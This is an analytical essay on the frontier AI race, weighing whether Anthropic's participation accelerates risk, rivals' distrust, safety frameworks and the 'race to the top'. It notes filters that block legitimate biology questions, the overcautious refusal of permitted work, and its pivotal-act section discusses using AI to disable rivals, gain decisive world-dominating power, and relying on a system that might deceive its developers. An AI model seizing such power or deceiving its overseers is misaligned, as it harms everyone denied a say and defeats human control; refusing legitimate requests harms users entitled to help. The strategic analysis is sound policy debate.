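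People who accepted the premise that others would build AI anyway have also made it truer by founding more AI companies. In May 2015 Altman wrote to Musk that humanity almost certainly could not be stopped from developing AI, and that it would be good for someone other than Google to get there first. They founded OpenAI that year. Five years later Amodei and several colleagues, who thought OpenAI took safety too lightly, left to found Anthropic. Both groups could truthfully say that somebody else was already building the technology.

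### How much one more developer speeds up the rest

The amount by which a developer accelerates AI is the time between when AI reaches a given level and when it would have reached that level without the developer. Nobody can observe the second date, and guesses about it depend on what the founders and investors would have done instead. If Anthropic's founders had stayed at OpenAI, there would have been one fewer competitor and more people arguing for caution inside the leading company. They might have gone into universities or government, which would probably have slowed the field but left fewer careful people with access to frontier models. Or investors might have put the same money into a different start-up, resulting in as much racing and less concern for safety.

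Carlsmith compares the world with Anthropic to a world without it, and feels worse about the one without it. He cautions that the comparison requires imagining what all of Anthropic's staff would be doing elsewhere, and that the company may have drawn in so many safety researchers that its absence looks worse than it would really have been. He says he is less sure than he would like to be that the company does more good than harm.

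A crude way to measure a developer's direct effect is to remove its models from the record. Without Claude models, the top score on the Artificial Analysis index would have been one point lower on 27 October 2026, and no lower the next day, when a Google model took first place. That suggests a tiny effect, but the result depends on the date, since Anthropic led again by 17 November. A more serious weakness is that the method assumes Google and OpenAI would have worked just as fast with no Anthropic to beat. According to the acceleration objection, they would have worked more slowly.

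The indirect effect shows up in what rivals did after a newcomer's move, most clearly after OpenAI launched ChatGPT. Google had comparable language models but was in no hurry to release them. Within about ten weeks of the launch, it announced its own chatbot, and the following April it merged its two AI laboratories. OpenAI, the newcomer in this case, was founded to make AI safer. In a smaller example, Anthropic released Claude Code, an agent that writes software from a programmer's command line, in February 2025. OpenAI released a similar tool in April and Google in June. All three companies were already working on programming agents, so this may show only that the rivals copied a format.

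These episodes show that a newcomer can change when its rivals release products. They are much weaker evidence that it changes when AI becomes dangerous, which depends on research and chips as well as launches. Zarkesh believes that Anthropic has significantly accelerated the race by pushing the frontier itself, by giving Chinese developers better models to distil, and by pressing OpenAI and Google to concentrate on recursive self-improvement. He saw the company from inside, but he doesn't estimate the acceleration in months. Amodei concedes that being ahead speeds up the field. His concession is good evidence of an effect because it runs against his interest, but he doesn't estimate its size either.

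### A break-even calculation

Even without knowing the true figures, one can work out how much safety a developer has to supply to make up for lost time. Suppose that the risk of catastrophe halves with every $H$ months of extra preparation before AI reaches a dangerous level. A developer that brings that level forward by $a$ months multiplies the risk by $2^{a/H}$. If its safety work then removes a share $r$ of the risk, the two effects cancel when

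$$(1-r)\,2^{a/H} = 1, \qquad \text{or} \qquad r = 1 - 2^{-a/H}$$

Amodei wrote in September that an extra year or two, if developers spent it on alignment, could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong. If "greatly" means by half, $H$ is roughly between 12 and 24. The last column of the table is for readers who think extra time helps much less.

| Months lost | Risk halves every 12 months | Every 24 months | Every 60 months |
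|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6% | 3% | 1% |
| 3 | 16% | 8% | 3% |
| 6 | 29% | 16% | 7% |
| 12 | 50% | 29% | 13% |

For example, if the risk starts at 20% and halves every 24 months, losing six months raises it to about 23.8%. The developer then has to remove 16% of that risk to get back to 20%.

The share $r$ is a share of the total risk from all developers, so a developer that makes only its own models safer can remove no more than the part that comes from them. If that part is a third, halving it removes a sixth of the total, which justifies three to six months of acceleration at Amodei's values of $H$. To justify more, the developer has to make its rivals' models safer too, or get governments to act. Carlsmith's list of the good things Anthropic might do includes publishing alignment research, demonstrating alarming behaviour in models and supporting regulation. But he is wary of counting on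 such actions when they would seriously hurt the company commercially, so a realistic value for $r$ includes only the effect of what the developer would do despite that harm.

A month may not be worth the same at every stage. Amodei thinks that a slowdown in 2023 would have achieved little, because the models were too primitive to learn from; he compares it to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. On this view, whatever acceleration Anthropic caused in its early years was cheap. But time is valuable now, according to the same essay, and Anthropic has moved to the front of the field and is trying to automate its own research. So if he is right about the value of time, the acceleration objection is much stronger in 2026 than when the company was founded. (Legislators could have used the earlier years as well, which makes the early acceleration look less cheap.)

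The calculation also leaves out the benefits of getting AI sooner. Amodei feels these personally because his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. Anyone who puts enough weight on earlier cures will accept a smaller $r$. Carlsmith doubts this changes the answer for superintelligence. He thinks even a person who cared only about their own life would probably do better to wait at least a few years while safety research improved.

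### Zarkesh's letter

In a letter published on 26 November 2026, Zarkesh writes that Anthropic selects for altruistic people and that an immense care for the world drives Amodei. But he objects to the effects of the company's founding belief that it is more likely than its competitors to do good. Keeping the company ahead then seems altruistic, and compromises on safety become easier to justify if they protect the lead. Inside the company, he was disturbed by how much it took to win support for any decision that might risk falling behind. One of his examples is the dropped commitment to pause unilaterally, which Calvin had also raised.

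The letter's more original argument is about rivals. Anthropic justifies advancing frontier AI largely by saying that it does not trust anyone else to lead. Zarkesh worries that this rewards the company for thinking badly of its competitors, particularly Altman and OpenAI, because thinking better of them would weaken its case for moving fast. He says individuals have the same incentive. People who have built their identity around doing good find it painful to consider that their work may be harmful, and a low opinion of competitors helps them avoid that thought.

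In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, enmity ($e$) is a fixed number. Zarkesh in effect argues that the race itself raises it. If enmity rises on both sides from $e = 0.5$ to $e = 1$, the safety level the leader can keep falls from 0.6 to 0.3 when capabilities are public and the gap between the two teams is 0.3.

Ivan Vendrov, another former employee, who worked at Anthropic about three years earlier, makes a similar observation in *Anthropic are the Good Guys* (2026). In his view, the company accumulates power only in ways that let its people see themselves as good, or at least as no worse than Altman. He does not regard this as a trick and says the company has made serious sacrifices to live up to the image, but a company that judges itself against a rival it despises is using a low standard.

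Zarkesh values Anthropic's alignment research, its work with politicians on regulation and the example it has set for other companies on safety and openness, and he thinks it has done a huge amount to alert people to AI's dangers. He also praises its recent sacrifices, including embedding evaluators, delaying its next large training run and moving a substantial number of capabilities researchers to safety work. But he finds it hard to justify the company's net effect on the world, because of the acceleration and because he thinks its "dogmatic and hawkish views" of competitors and China have held back cooperation.

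Zarkesh's main example is OpenAI's decision to publish its models' perplexity losses, which measure how well a model predicts text. Companies normally guard these figures closely, but developers could use them to agree on a pace. Zarkesh calls the disclosure "a true olive branch", though he allows that OpenAI may have expected a mechanism based on perplexity to suit its own competitive position. According to *Anthropic离职研究员：阿莫迪和奥尔特曼不妨坐下来好好谈谈* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家, Amodei gave it a single sentence in an essay, which Zarkesh thought extremely dismissive. Zarkesh wrote that it is hard to lead by example once you have alienated the people you hoped to influence. He would like Amodei and Altman to talk to each other more, and he ends the letter by urging his former colleagues to get out of the company and talk to other people in the industry.

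Anthropic's distrust of OpenAI may be justified even though the company has an incentive to distrust its rival, and Zarkesh himself accepts that the distrust has historical reasons. He isn't a neutral witness either. He has left Anthropic, which he says few people do, and has his own reasons to believe that leaving was right. The letter is persuasive on the narrower point that outsiders shouldn't accept Anthropic's low opinion of its rivals on the company's word, because the argument for taking part relies partly on that opinion and the company has a stake in keeping it low.

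### "Someone worse would do it"

Some people would object to the developer taking part even if the break-even calculation came out in its favour. Leaders of AI companies admit that superintelligent machines might well destroy humanity, but go ahead because they expect to race more safely than the others. Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, calls this an excuse. His *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals* (So8res, 2026) asks whether it is moral to build something that threatens everyone's life because you think you can do it more safely than the competition. If several people are plotting to kill a man, a newcomer may not kill him first on the grounds that his method is slightly less likely to work.

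In 1973 the philosopher Bernard Williams imagined a similar case. George, an unemployed chemist who opposes chemical and biological weapons, has the chance to take a job developing them. If he refuses, the job will go to someone who would pursue the work with more zeal. A person who counts only consequences will tell George to take it. Williams thought this ignored each person's special responsibility for their own actions. Taking the job is also easier to defend than Anthropic's work in one respect, because George would do good by working slowly, whereas a frontier developer has to work about as fast as the rivals it is trying to improve on.

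Defenders of taking part compare the developer to a surgeon, who may perform an operation that could kill the patient if the patient is likely to die without it. The comparison is fair if the world is already in serious danger from other developers. But a surgeon asks the patient first, and no AI company has asked the billions of people it puts at risk. Carlsmith accepts this objection. He puts the chance that the technology destroys humanity's future at 10% or more, and says that Anthropic itself might play an important role in that. He thinks no private company should be in a position to impose such a risk on everyone.

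He joined anyway, to help write the document that describes how Claude should behave. He thinks the medical and economic benefits of superintelligence do not currently justify the danger, so the only viable justification for trying to build it is that somebody else might. He adds that people also misuse this justification, for instance when they simply want to be part of the action. His decision did not depend on Anthropic being good for the world overall. Someone can do good inside a harmful institution if their own work counteracts the harm, and he thinks this is true of several safety researchers he knows at companies he trusts less.

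Carlsmith also answers the objection that Anthropic should do what it would want every developer to do, which is to stop. The race resembles a prisoner's dilemma, in which each player gains by racing whatever the others do, although all would be better off if nobody raced. Following the rule it wants everyone to follow makes sense for a developer if the others reason the same way and will make the same choice. But in 2025 some developers had said that they would race regardless, and Anthropic's restraint would not have changed their minds. If the leaders who now say they favour a slower pace mean it, his reply is weaker than it was. Carlsmith thinks a time may come when Anthropic should drop out alone, and wishes he were more confident that it would.

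Fortune reports that departing employees have asked their former colleagues whether they want to keep working on a technology that could cause a catastrophe. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in 2026, came up when the broadcaster Anderson Cooper asked Amodei whether he earnestly believed that AI could kill all humans. According to Soares, Amodei changed the subject by insisting that Coxon had not mainly been worried about Anthropic, which Coxon promptly denied. Soares regards this sort of evasion as a failure of duty. He is unsure whether building the technology is wrong in these circumstances, but he is confident that anyone who builds it must do everything in their power to "change the circumstances". Anthropic warned its investors about extinction the following month, so Soares's complaint is about what Amodei will say to a television audience.

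Soares, a critic, and Carlsmith, an employee, are closer on ethics than one might expect. Both think that a developer in this position owes the world a serious effort to make the race unnecessary. Whether Anthropic is making that effort is a question of fact, as are how many months it has accelerated the field, how much of the risk it removes, how its rivals are likely to respond and how hard alignment is. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic looks very good if careful engineering can solve alignment. If the problems go well beyond that, a company can be the best of the alternatives and still not be good enough.

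People can accept the same figures and still disagree about the ethics. If a developer lowers the world's risk from 20% to 15% but causes some of the remaining 15% itself, someone who judges by outcomes will welcome it. Someone who thinks that nobody may gamble with other people's lives without their consent will object, whatever the measurements of acceleration show. But a person who judges by outcomes also has a reason to want firm rules. The developer estimates its own benefit and stands to earn billions if the estimate is favourable, and Zarkesh did not see how distorted his own reasoning had become until he had left.

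## Why good intentions do not reassure rivals

Suppose a company wants a lead in AI only to make AI safe, and has judged its own effect on the world correctly. Its rivals can see only that it wants to be ahead of them, and how much this should worry them depends on how far ahead it could get.

### What a winner could do

In the extreme case, a developer would gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to dominate everyone else. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined this advantage only by what its holder could do, so a charity and a dictatorship with the same machines would have the same advantage.

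According to Bostrom, whether anyone gets such an advantage depends on how long AI takes to go from roughly human ability to far beyond it, and on how far the leading project is ahead of the next. If the transition takes days, a leader that is a few months ahead finishes before anyone else starts. If it takes decades, rivals can catch up by copying or stealing the leader's work and hiring its staff. In between, either could happen. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have been overtaking one another within weeks, so probably only a very fast transition would leave one of them alone in the lead.

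Rivals have reason to plan against even a 5% chance that AI will let someone subject them permanently. AI might not give anyone this much power, since armies take years to equip and states with nuclear weapons could threaten to retaliate. The United States was the only nuclear power from 1945 to 1949 and did not take over the world. That history is only partly reassuring, because American leaders had few bombs at first and a war would have killed millions, whereas someone with a decisive advantage from AI might win without fighting.

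The leader's good intentions do little to remove this fear. Nobody can observe them, and they may not last, because founders retire, governments take companies over and people change their minds once they have power. Even a winner who stayed kind forever would deprive everyone else of a say in their own future. The political philosopher Philip Pettit argues that a slave with a gentle master is still unfree, because the master could take away his comforts at any time.

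Altman's early plan for OpenAI is a good example of well-intentioned power. It became public with the founders' other emails during Musk's lawsuit against the company. According to *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, Altman proposed in June 2015 that a foundation should own the technology and use it "for the good of the world". Altman, Musk, Bill Gates and two other technology billionaires would decide what that meant when it was not obvious. Altman may have been entirely sincere, but more than seven billion other people would have had no vote on those decisions.

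### Fear without malice

International relations scholars have studied how well-meaning states come to fear one another. In a security dilemma, the steps one state takes to make itself safer make other states less safe. A state enlarges its army because it fears attack. Its neighbour cannot tell that this is the reason and enlarges its own army, which leaves both in more danger than before. Robert Jervis, who gave the standard analysis in 1978, argued that the dilemma is worst when attacking is easier than defending and when preparations for the two look alike. Building tanks alarms other states more than building a fortress does, because tanks can be used to invade as well as to defend.

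Frontier AI is close to Jervis's worst case, in which attack has the advantage and rivals can't tell offensive preparations from defensive ones. Chips that run alignment experiments can also train a stronger model, and a model that finds software flaws for its owner to repair can also find flaws to attack. Until a developer starts using its lead for safety, it looks the same as one that means to win. Whether AI favours attack is less clear, because defenders can use the same models. But if anyone did gain a decisive strategic advantage, everyone else's defences would by definition have failed.

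AI developers were reading hostile motives into one another's safety work years ago. In 2016, DeepMind, Google and several other companies set up the Partnership on AI, a forum on responsible development. Greg Brockman, one of OpenAI's founders, wrote in January 2018 that DeepMind's Demis Hassabis had created the forum to steal OpenAI's thunder. He may have been right, but if rivals can see a discussion forum as a competitive manoeuvre, they are unlikely to trust a frontier model just because its makers built it for safety's sake.

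If rivals could read each other's minds, the security dilemma would go away, but the commitment problem would not. James Fearon explained in 1995 how two sides that would both rather bargain than fight may still fail to reach a bargain, because the side that is growing stronger cannot bind itself to honour it later. Robert Powell showed in 2006 that large, rapid shifts in power make this problem severe. The rising side can offer compensation in advance, but only out of what it already has, which may be tiny compared with what it will soon be able to take.

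A developer might sincerely promise to slow down once it is far enough ahead, share the benefits and accept outside control. But it would have to keep that promise when it was at its strongest and the people it had promised were at their weakest, and no court could enforce the promise against a company that dominated the world. The developer's leaders might not even feel that they were breaking it. If they still believed that they were more careful than anyone else, as Zarkesh says people at Anthropic do, keeping control would seem responsible to them.

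OpenAI's founders faced the commitment problem among themselves in 2017, when they were planning to add a for-profit company. Musk wanted control at the start, and wrote that this would "change quickly" as the board grew to 12 or 16 people and his influence fell to about a quarter. On 20 September Brockman and Ilya Sutskever replied that the plan gave him a path to "unilateral absolute control over the AGI" (artificial general intelligence, AI that equals people at almost everything). They acknowledged that he had said he didn't want such control, but feared he would choose to keep it once the company made real progress, "despite current intent to the contrary". Musk had told them that their greatest power was their ability to leave, and they answered that by then the company would matter far more than any individual.

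Musk broke off the talks nine minutes later. The negotiators had worked together for almost two years, and Brockman and Sutskever described OpenAI's goal in the same email as making the future good and avoiding an AGI dictatorship. They still could not find a promise about future control that all of them believed. A competitor or a foreign government has far less reason to believe such a promise.

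### Stopping everyone else by force

A developer that can't reassure its rivals might consider making them harmless instead. One way to do this would be a pivotal act, a single action, made possible by advanced AI, that ends the danger from other AI projects, for example by stopping them. Some researchers use the term more broadly for any event that drastically improves humanity's chances, which need not threaten anybody. For example, an AI might copy fifty alignment researchers into computers and run them at 10,000 times normal speed, giving each of them more than 800 years of working time in a month.

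In *AGI Ruin* (2022), Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued that a pivotal act is necessary because chips are everywhere and AI methods keep improving and spreading. Once one developer can build a system capable of destroying the world, weaker developers will soon be able to as well. He expects five more to have that ability within two years. If all the big developers hold back, they only delay this. A leader that builds a weak, safe system doesn't prevent it either, because somebody else will build the strong one. He concludes that the leader has to use its AI to stop the others while few of them have the capability.

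His usual example is burning all GPUs, the chips that developers use to train AI. He says he does not advocate this and chose it as a mild overestimate of the power required. He also thinks that any act strong enough to work would need an AI so powerful that its limits alone would not make it safe, so the developer would first have to solve alignment, and do so on the first try. In his view, nobody is on course to do that.

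Andrew Critch, another AI safety researcher, answered this argument in *“Pivotal Act” Intentions* (2022). He agrees that AGI could cause extinction, and that if the world lets every project continue, one of them will probably build an unsafe system. But he doesn't agree that the first careful developer should therefore attack the others. He worries mainly about the years before the act, when the developer only intends it.

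The developer has to recruit people who will at least tolerate a plan to hack, sabotage or threaten everyone else in the field. Such people find it hard to cooperate in good faith with outsiders, who find them alarming. As the company grows and its staff know one another less well, a newcomer who questions the plan starts to look like a possible traitor, so the distrust spreads inside the company too.

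Then some of the staff leave, and the rivals find out. They now have grounds to fear for their property and even their physical safety, so they race harder and take more risks. They may also try to shut the developer down before it is ready. The developer knows this, so it will feel pressure to use a powerful system quickly once it has one. It would then be rushing one of the most dangerous interventions anyone has ever attempted, relying on a system that might be deceiving it.

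Critch instead proposes that a company show neutral but influential outsiders what its systems can do, well before AGI, and let them help bring in regulation. He objects to AI developers planning to disable AI hardware in an emergency, but not, in principle, to humanity developing ways to do so.

Many of the replies to Critch attacked this alternative. John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, pointed to gain-of-function research, in which biologists make pathogens more dangerous in order to study them. He wrote that the world has not banned it, despite many frightening demonstrations and ideas for regulation. Yudkowsky told Critch to get it banned first, since that should be vastly simpler than controlling AI. Wentworth added that Critch had listed the costs of acting alone without comparing them to the difficulty of getting all the major governments to act together. Critch answered that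 Wentworth was judging the act apart from the intentions that have to come before it. Wentworth still thought a developer acting alone was several orders of magnitude more likely to succeed, even after allowing for how others would react.

Another commenter asked what the developer would do the day after it burned the GPUs. Governments would regard it as an enemy and rebuild the chip factories. To prevent that, it would need an AI able to defeat the world's armies, and would more or less have to become the world's government. In other words, it would need the decisive strategic advantage that its rivals fear. This seems to be the best reply to Wentworth, because it is about whether the act would work and applies even if nobody finds out beforehand. It casts doubt on his "orders of magnitude" but doesn't show that governments will cooperate.

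One suggested compromise is that nobody should found a company to carry out a pivotal act, but a good person who happens to gain the ability should use it. Rivals would have little reason to find this rule comforting, because if careful developers generally followed it, each would be a potential attacker, whatever its current plans.

About a year after the post, Wentworth conceded that he should lose some credit for his prediction because the world had moved slightly closer to governments stopping AI development. In 2022, Critch was relieved that DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic did not seem to hold the pivotal-act philosophy, but some critics now say Anthropic does.

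### A chain of distrustful founders

The founders of the leading AI companies knew one another well and all said they cared about safety, so the history of these companies is a fair test of whether good intentions reassure people. DeepMind, the first, was founded in 2010, when one of its founders, Shane Legg, was already warning that AI might cause human extinction. Google bought DeepMind in 2014, and a year later Altman and Musk started OpenAI so that someone other than Google might get to AGI first.

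Musk directed most of his distrust at Hassabis. He wrote in February 2016 that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress" and that its victory would be really bad news, given its "one mind to rule the world philosophy". PC Gamer's *Elon Musk, Sam Altman and the world's billionaires are terrified* reprints messages from two years later in which Shivon Zilis, who advised Musk on OpenAI, urged him to find some way to slow Hassabis down. She could see no other action that was so clearly good, and thought it irresponsible not to try. Musk doubted that he could do it in any meaningful way.

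Nando de Freitas, who reported to Hassabis at DeepMind at the time, told The Decoder (2024) that most of the claims about the company in the emails were "absolute rubbish". He said he and his colleagues were simply scientists who had opened their labs to Musk and the others and had their openness abused. That may be true, but Hassabis had no way to prove in 2015 what he would do with a technology that did not exist yet.

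Within five years OpenAI's own staff felt the same way about its leaders. Amodei has said he left over those leaders' sincerity, not over technical disagreements, according to The Decoder. In June 2026 he asked why anyone would argue with people whose vision they do not share and whom they do not trust, and told an interviewer, "you go off and do your thing" (Business Today, 2026).

Keach Hagey and Berber Jin of the Wall Street Journal give a messier account, which To Vima republished. In 2018, they write, Altman persuaded Amodei to stay by promising that Brockman and Sutskever would not be in charge. Amodei soon learned that Altman had also told those two they could fire him. In his last weeks at the company, Amodei wrote a memo that distinguished companies that sell products from companies that work for the public good, and recommended a mix of 25% market and 75% public good. But he had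 also quarrelled with his colleagues about promotion, credit and a meeting with Barack Obama that nobody had told him about. It's hard to say, perhaps even for the people involved, how much of the split was about safety.

Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman’s trustworthiness* (2026) reports that Sutskever and Amodei had both compiled memos about Altman's conduct. In 2023 Sutskever said that Altman was not the person to have "the finger on the button for AGI", according to the journalist Karen Hao, cited in Fortune (2025). Sutskever and other board members dismissed Altman that November, but Altman was back within five days, and Sutskever left the following year to start Safe Superintelligence. Musk had meanwhile founded another competitor, xAI. Mira Murati, OpenAI's former technology chief, had also told staff that she was uncomfortable about Altman leading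 them to AGI. She founded Thinking Machines Lab in 2025.

Did any of this make the race safer? The model by Armstrong and colleagues allows a rough calculation, though they did not use it for this purpose. Suppose that a single developer has no one to race and keeps full safety. People who distrust it, with enmity $e$, value its success at $1-e$. If they found a rival, the two teams race, and each knows only its own capability. With $\mu = 1.5$ and $e$ at least one half, the winner's safety averages $1/(1+e)$. Each team wins half the time, so the founders can expect

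$$\frac{1-e/2}{1+e}$$

This equals $1-e$ when $e$ is exactly one half, so founding a rival makes sense to the founders only if they think the first developer's success would be at least half as bad as a disaster. At $e = 1$ they gain a lot, from 0 to 0.25. But a bystander who trusts both teams equally never gains, because the only change for them is a fall in safety, to a half at $e = 1$. So the founding helps the rest of the world only if the founders are right about how much better they are.

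The calculation is unfair to OpenAI's founders because another company might have challenged DeepMind anyway, and because the model allows only one winner, whereas they hoped for several. Brockman wrote in 2016 that if many agents had about the same capabilities, they could keep any one bad actor in check. The plan worked to the extent that no single company controls frontier AI in December 2026. But a reader commenting on the *OpenAI Email Archives* says that Musk and his partners dramatically intensified a race in which DeepMind had had no real competitor, and ChatGPT's effect on Google is further evidence of this. OpenAI's founding probably made domination by one company less likely and a dangerous race more likely. Nobody knows whether that was better overall, because nobody knows what DeepMind would have done on its own.

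Anthropic joined a race that was already under way, so it probably added less to it than OpenAI had, and it brought some good habits. But once they left OpenAI, about a dozen people who worried about its leadership were no longer in a position to restrain it. Sutskever's departure had the same drawback. Safe Superintelligence sells nothing, so it puts little visible pressure on others to hurry, but it has also done little in public that would make them more careful. Each new company promised to be more trustworthy than the last, but its promise did not satisfy its rivals or the people who left to found the next one.

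### What might make good intent believable

According to Fortune (2026), Amodei wrote in August 2026 that the public's negative view of AI is "fundamentally a crisis of trust". More assurances are unlikely to end it. An action can be more convincing than words if it is a costly signal, meaning that a developer with bad intentions would lose too much by imitating it.

How much a sacrifice reassures a rival depends on how much more likely a sincere developer is to make it than an opportunist. Suppose a rival initially thinks a developer is equally likely to be sincere or opportunistic, and a sincere developer would make the sacrifice nine times out of ten. If an opportunist would make it six times out of ten, because it also attracts customers, seeing the sacrifice raises the rival's estimate that the developer is sincere only from 50% to 60%. If an opportunist would make it one time in ten,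 the estimate rises to 90%.

OpenAI's early policy of sharing its research was a weaker signal of good intentions. Sutskever wrote privately in January 2016 that it would be fine to stop sharing the science as AGI came closer, though sharing was the right strategy for the time being "for recruitment purposes". Anthropic's precautions raise a similar doubt because they are also a selling point. Hagey and Jin report that its brand strategy is to present the company as the "healthy alternative" to its competitors. The precautions may still be sincere, but outsiders can learn less from them than from a sacrifice with no commercial reward, such as permanently giving up part of a lead. However, such a sacrifice may also allow a less careful developer to take first place.

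A signal can reassure one rival and alarm another. Anthropic's refusal to sell to companies based in China costs it revenue and may impress people in Washington, but it looks like evidence of hostility to people in Beijing.

Even a perfect signal shows only a developer's present intentions. Suppose a rival is 90% sure that those intentions are good, and each year there is a 5% chance that control will pass to people with different aims. After ten years, the rival can be only 54% sure that people with good intentions are in charge. Inspection helps because it can continue for as long as the danger does. Inspectors can count chips and check what a company is training, and embedded evaluators might notice a change of course early. But they see conduct, not aims, and much of that conduct is ambiguous for the reasons Jervis gave. Inspection also exposes secrets, and experiences like the one De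 Freitas complained about, with visitors to DeepMind, make companies less willing to admit outsiders.

Dividing control is a more direct answer to the commitment problem, since it makes the leader's future intentions matter less. In 2017, Brockman and Sutskever wanted an "ironclad" agreement that no one person would ever have absolute control of AGI. OpenAI did end up with a board that could dismiss its chief executive. But when the board dismissed Altman in 2023, nearly all the staff threatened to leave unless he returned, and he was back within a week. The courts have not settled whether OpenAI broke its founding promises. In May 2026 a jury rejected Musk's claims because he had filed them too late, without deciding whether they had merit (Goldman, 2026, *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*). Even an independent board would not reassure China if all its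 members were American, because control would still be in American hands.

Sharing the benefits should reduce enmity, because a rival that will receive part of the winnings has less to lose from coming second. Money suits this purpose fairly well, because a developer can pay it out while the developer is still weak enough for others to enforce the deal. Power is much harder to share. In 2017, according to Hagey and Jin, Brockman suggested that OpenAI could sell AGI to the nuclear powers on the United Nations Security Council, to preserve the balance between them. That might have reassured Russia and China, but it seemed tantamount to treason to Amodei, who considered resigning.

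## How rival companies respond

When one developer takes a precaution, its competitors can match it, ignore it or fight to stop anyone from requiring it. In the race models, competitors mostly exploit the precaution. If the leader binds itself to full safety, a close runner-up cuts corners and overtakes it. Amodei's case for Anthropic depends on competitors matching its precautions instead.

### The race to the top

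Amodei uses "race to the top" to mean that one developer shows that a responsible practice is possible, and "market-like forces" then lead the rest of the industry to adopt it. He does not mean building safe AI faster than others can build unsafe AI. Recruits and customers may prefer a company that has the practice. Competitors may adopt a safety method because somebody has published it and it works. Legislators may require all companies to follow a practice that one adopted voluntarily. Amodei compares the market forces to Adam Smith's invisible hand, and thinks people underestimate them because nobody directs them.

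He admits that leading also speeds up the field, but adds in a footnote that a company can still run a race to the top from behind, with less force. This weakens the case for being first, because the benefit of leading is only the influence it adds to what a close second would have. Anthropic has to weigh that added influence against all the acceleration that leading causes, and nobody has measured either.

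### Recruits and customers

Whenever a recruit chooses Anthropic because of one of its practices, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down. Once a few recruits have done this, he writes, the other companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. This is plausible, because a precaution that attracts scarce researchers may cost less than outbidding a rival for them. But Amodei doesn't name the practices or the companies, so outsiders can't check the claim. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes the mechanism but suspects that it sends a distorted signal. Applicants who want to fit in at Anthropic have a reason to cite the practice whether or not it swayed them.

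One episode from 2024 roughly fits the pattern. Jan Leike, who co-led OpenAI's research on controlling superhuman AI, resigned that May, publicly complaining that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". He joined Anthropic on 28 May, the same day OpenAI announced a new safety committee of its board. Altman sat on the committee until September, so at first he was helping to oversee his own decisions. OpenAI was also getting a great deal of bad press, partly over contracts that stopped former staff from criticising it, so it might well have set up a committee even if Leike had not joined Anthropic.

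Customers mostly reward safety that protects them. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (1 December 2026) made this easier by introducing a Safety Index to help buyers choose models. The index combines four public tests with one of the firm's own, which checks whether common tricks can get past a model's refusals. A model must also answer harmless requests to score well, so a developer gains by making its filters precise as well as strict. But the index rates models, not companies, so it doesn't show buyers how well a developer guards its weights or whether it would hold back a dangerous system.

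Customers can also pressure developers to weaken safeguards. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 as a public version of its Mythos model with extra filters, which pass risky requests to an older, weaker model. According to Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, Anthropic's early data showed no such switch in more than 95% of sessions, but examples of oversensitive filters soon spread widely online. A laboratory loses working time whenever a filter blocks a legitimate biology question, but gets only a tiny share of the benefit if the same filter prevents a pandemic.

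### Safety frameworks after 2023

A frontier safety framework lists the dangerous abilities a developer will test its models for, the level at which each ability would require stronger safeguards, and what those safeguards would be. Anthropic published the first, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. OpenAI followed in December with its Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind in May 2024 with its Frontier Safety Framework. This sequence is the best-known evidence for a race to the top.

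The dates suggest that Anthropic influenced its rivals, but there were other possible influences. ARC Evals, a non-profit now called METR, had developed the idea and was promoting it to several companies. In July 2023 the White House got the main American developers to promise outside testing and public reporting, and that autumn the British government asked companies to publish their safety policies before its summit at Bletchley Park. In *Two Anthropics*, Dubach notes that the three frameworks share structural features, but says large laboratories facing similar regulatory pressure might have developed them in parallel. He also thinks competitors become less willing to copy Anthropic as it becomes a more serious threat to their revenue.

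The later adopters help to show whether companies were following Anthropic's example or responding to government pressure. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised governments that they would publish frameworks before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. Meta and xAI published theirs in February 2025, so they seem to have been responding to the deadline rather than to Anthropic. Two other signatories, the French company Mistral and the Chinese company now called Z.ai, still had no full framework in mid-2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). There was no penalty for breaking the promise, and Anthropic's example was evidently not enough by itself.

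OpenAI would probably have written some kind of safety policy in any case, but Anthropic and METR seem to have influenced its form and perhaps brought it forward by some months. As for whether competitors copied the substance, the institute's reviewers found that the frameworks had become fuller as American and European legal deadlines approached, yet still had "weak teeth". Some lacked measurable thresholds or independent audits. At Google DeepMind the reviewers couldn't tell which internal body could halt a release without the executives' agreement, and at OpenAI the leadership could overrule the safety advisory group. (Several companies, Anthropic included, have also loosened their promises to pause.)

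California's SB 53, which the governor signed in September 2025, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. Anthropic supported the bill, which is a fair example of a voluntary standard becoming compulsory. But each company still writes its own framework, so it can make compliance easy by committing to little.

Embedded evaluators became official policy much faster. In September 2026, Anthropic committed to admitting them, and Amodei notes that a White House accord has since recommended similar steps to the whole industry. By early December, the White House had given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). An auditor hired by the company may see much less than an evaluator with an employee's access. Officials also had other reasons to act in 2026, such as the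 attacks by OpenAI's agents.

### Safety reports and published methods

Rivals sometimes start a good practice before the company that talks most about safety does. Developers usually publish a system card with an important new model, a report on how they tested it and what risks they found. OpenAI set the example with a long system card for GPT-4 in March 2023, before Anthropic had released anything comparable. The format goes back to a 2018 proposal by Google researchers.

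AI developers commonly release a new model with a system card, which reports on its testing, but some have published the card late or not at all. In March 2025 Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro without one, then published it about three weeks later, after complaints. In April OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a card, saying it was not a frontier model. xAI released Grok 4 that July and published its card in August. Critics could embarrass Google and xAI into publishing because anyone can see when a report is missing, but they have a much harder time judging the quality of the testing behind it. Since January 2026 SB 53 has required large developers to publish a report with each new frontier model.

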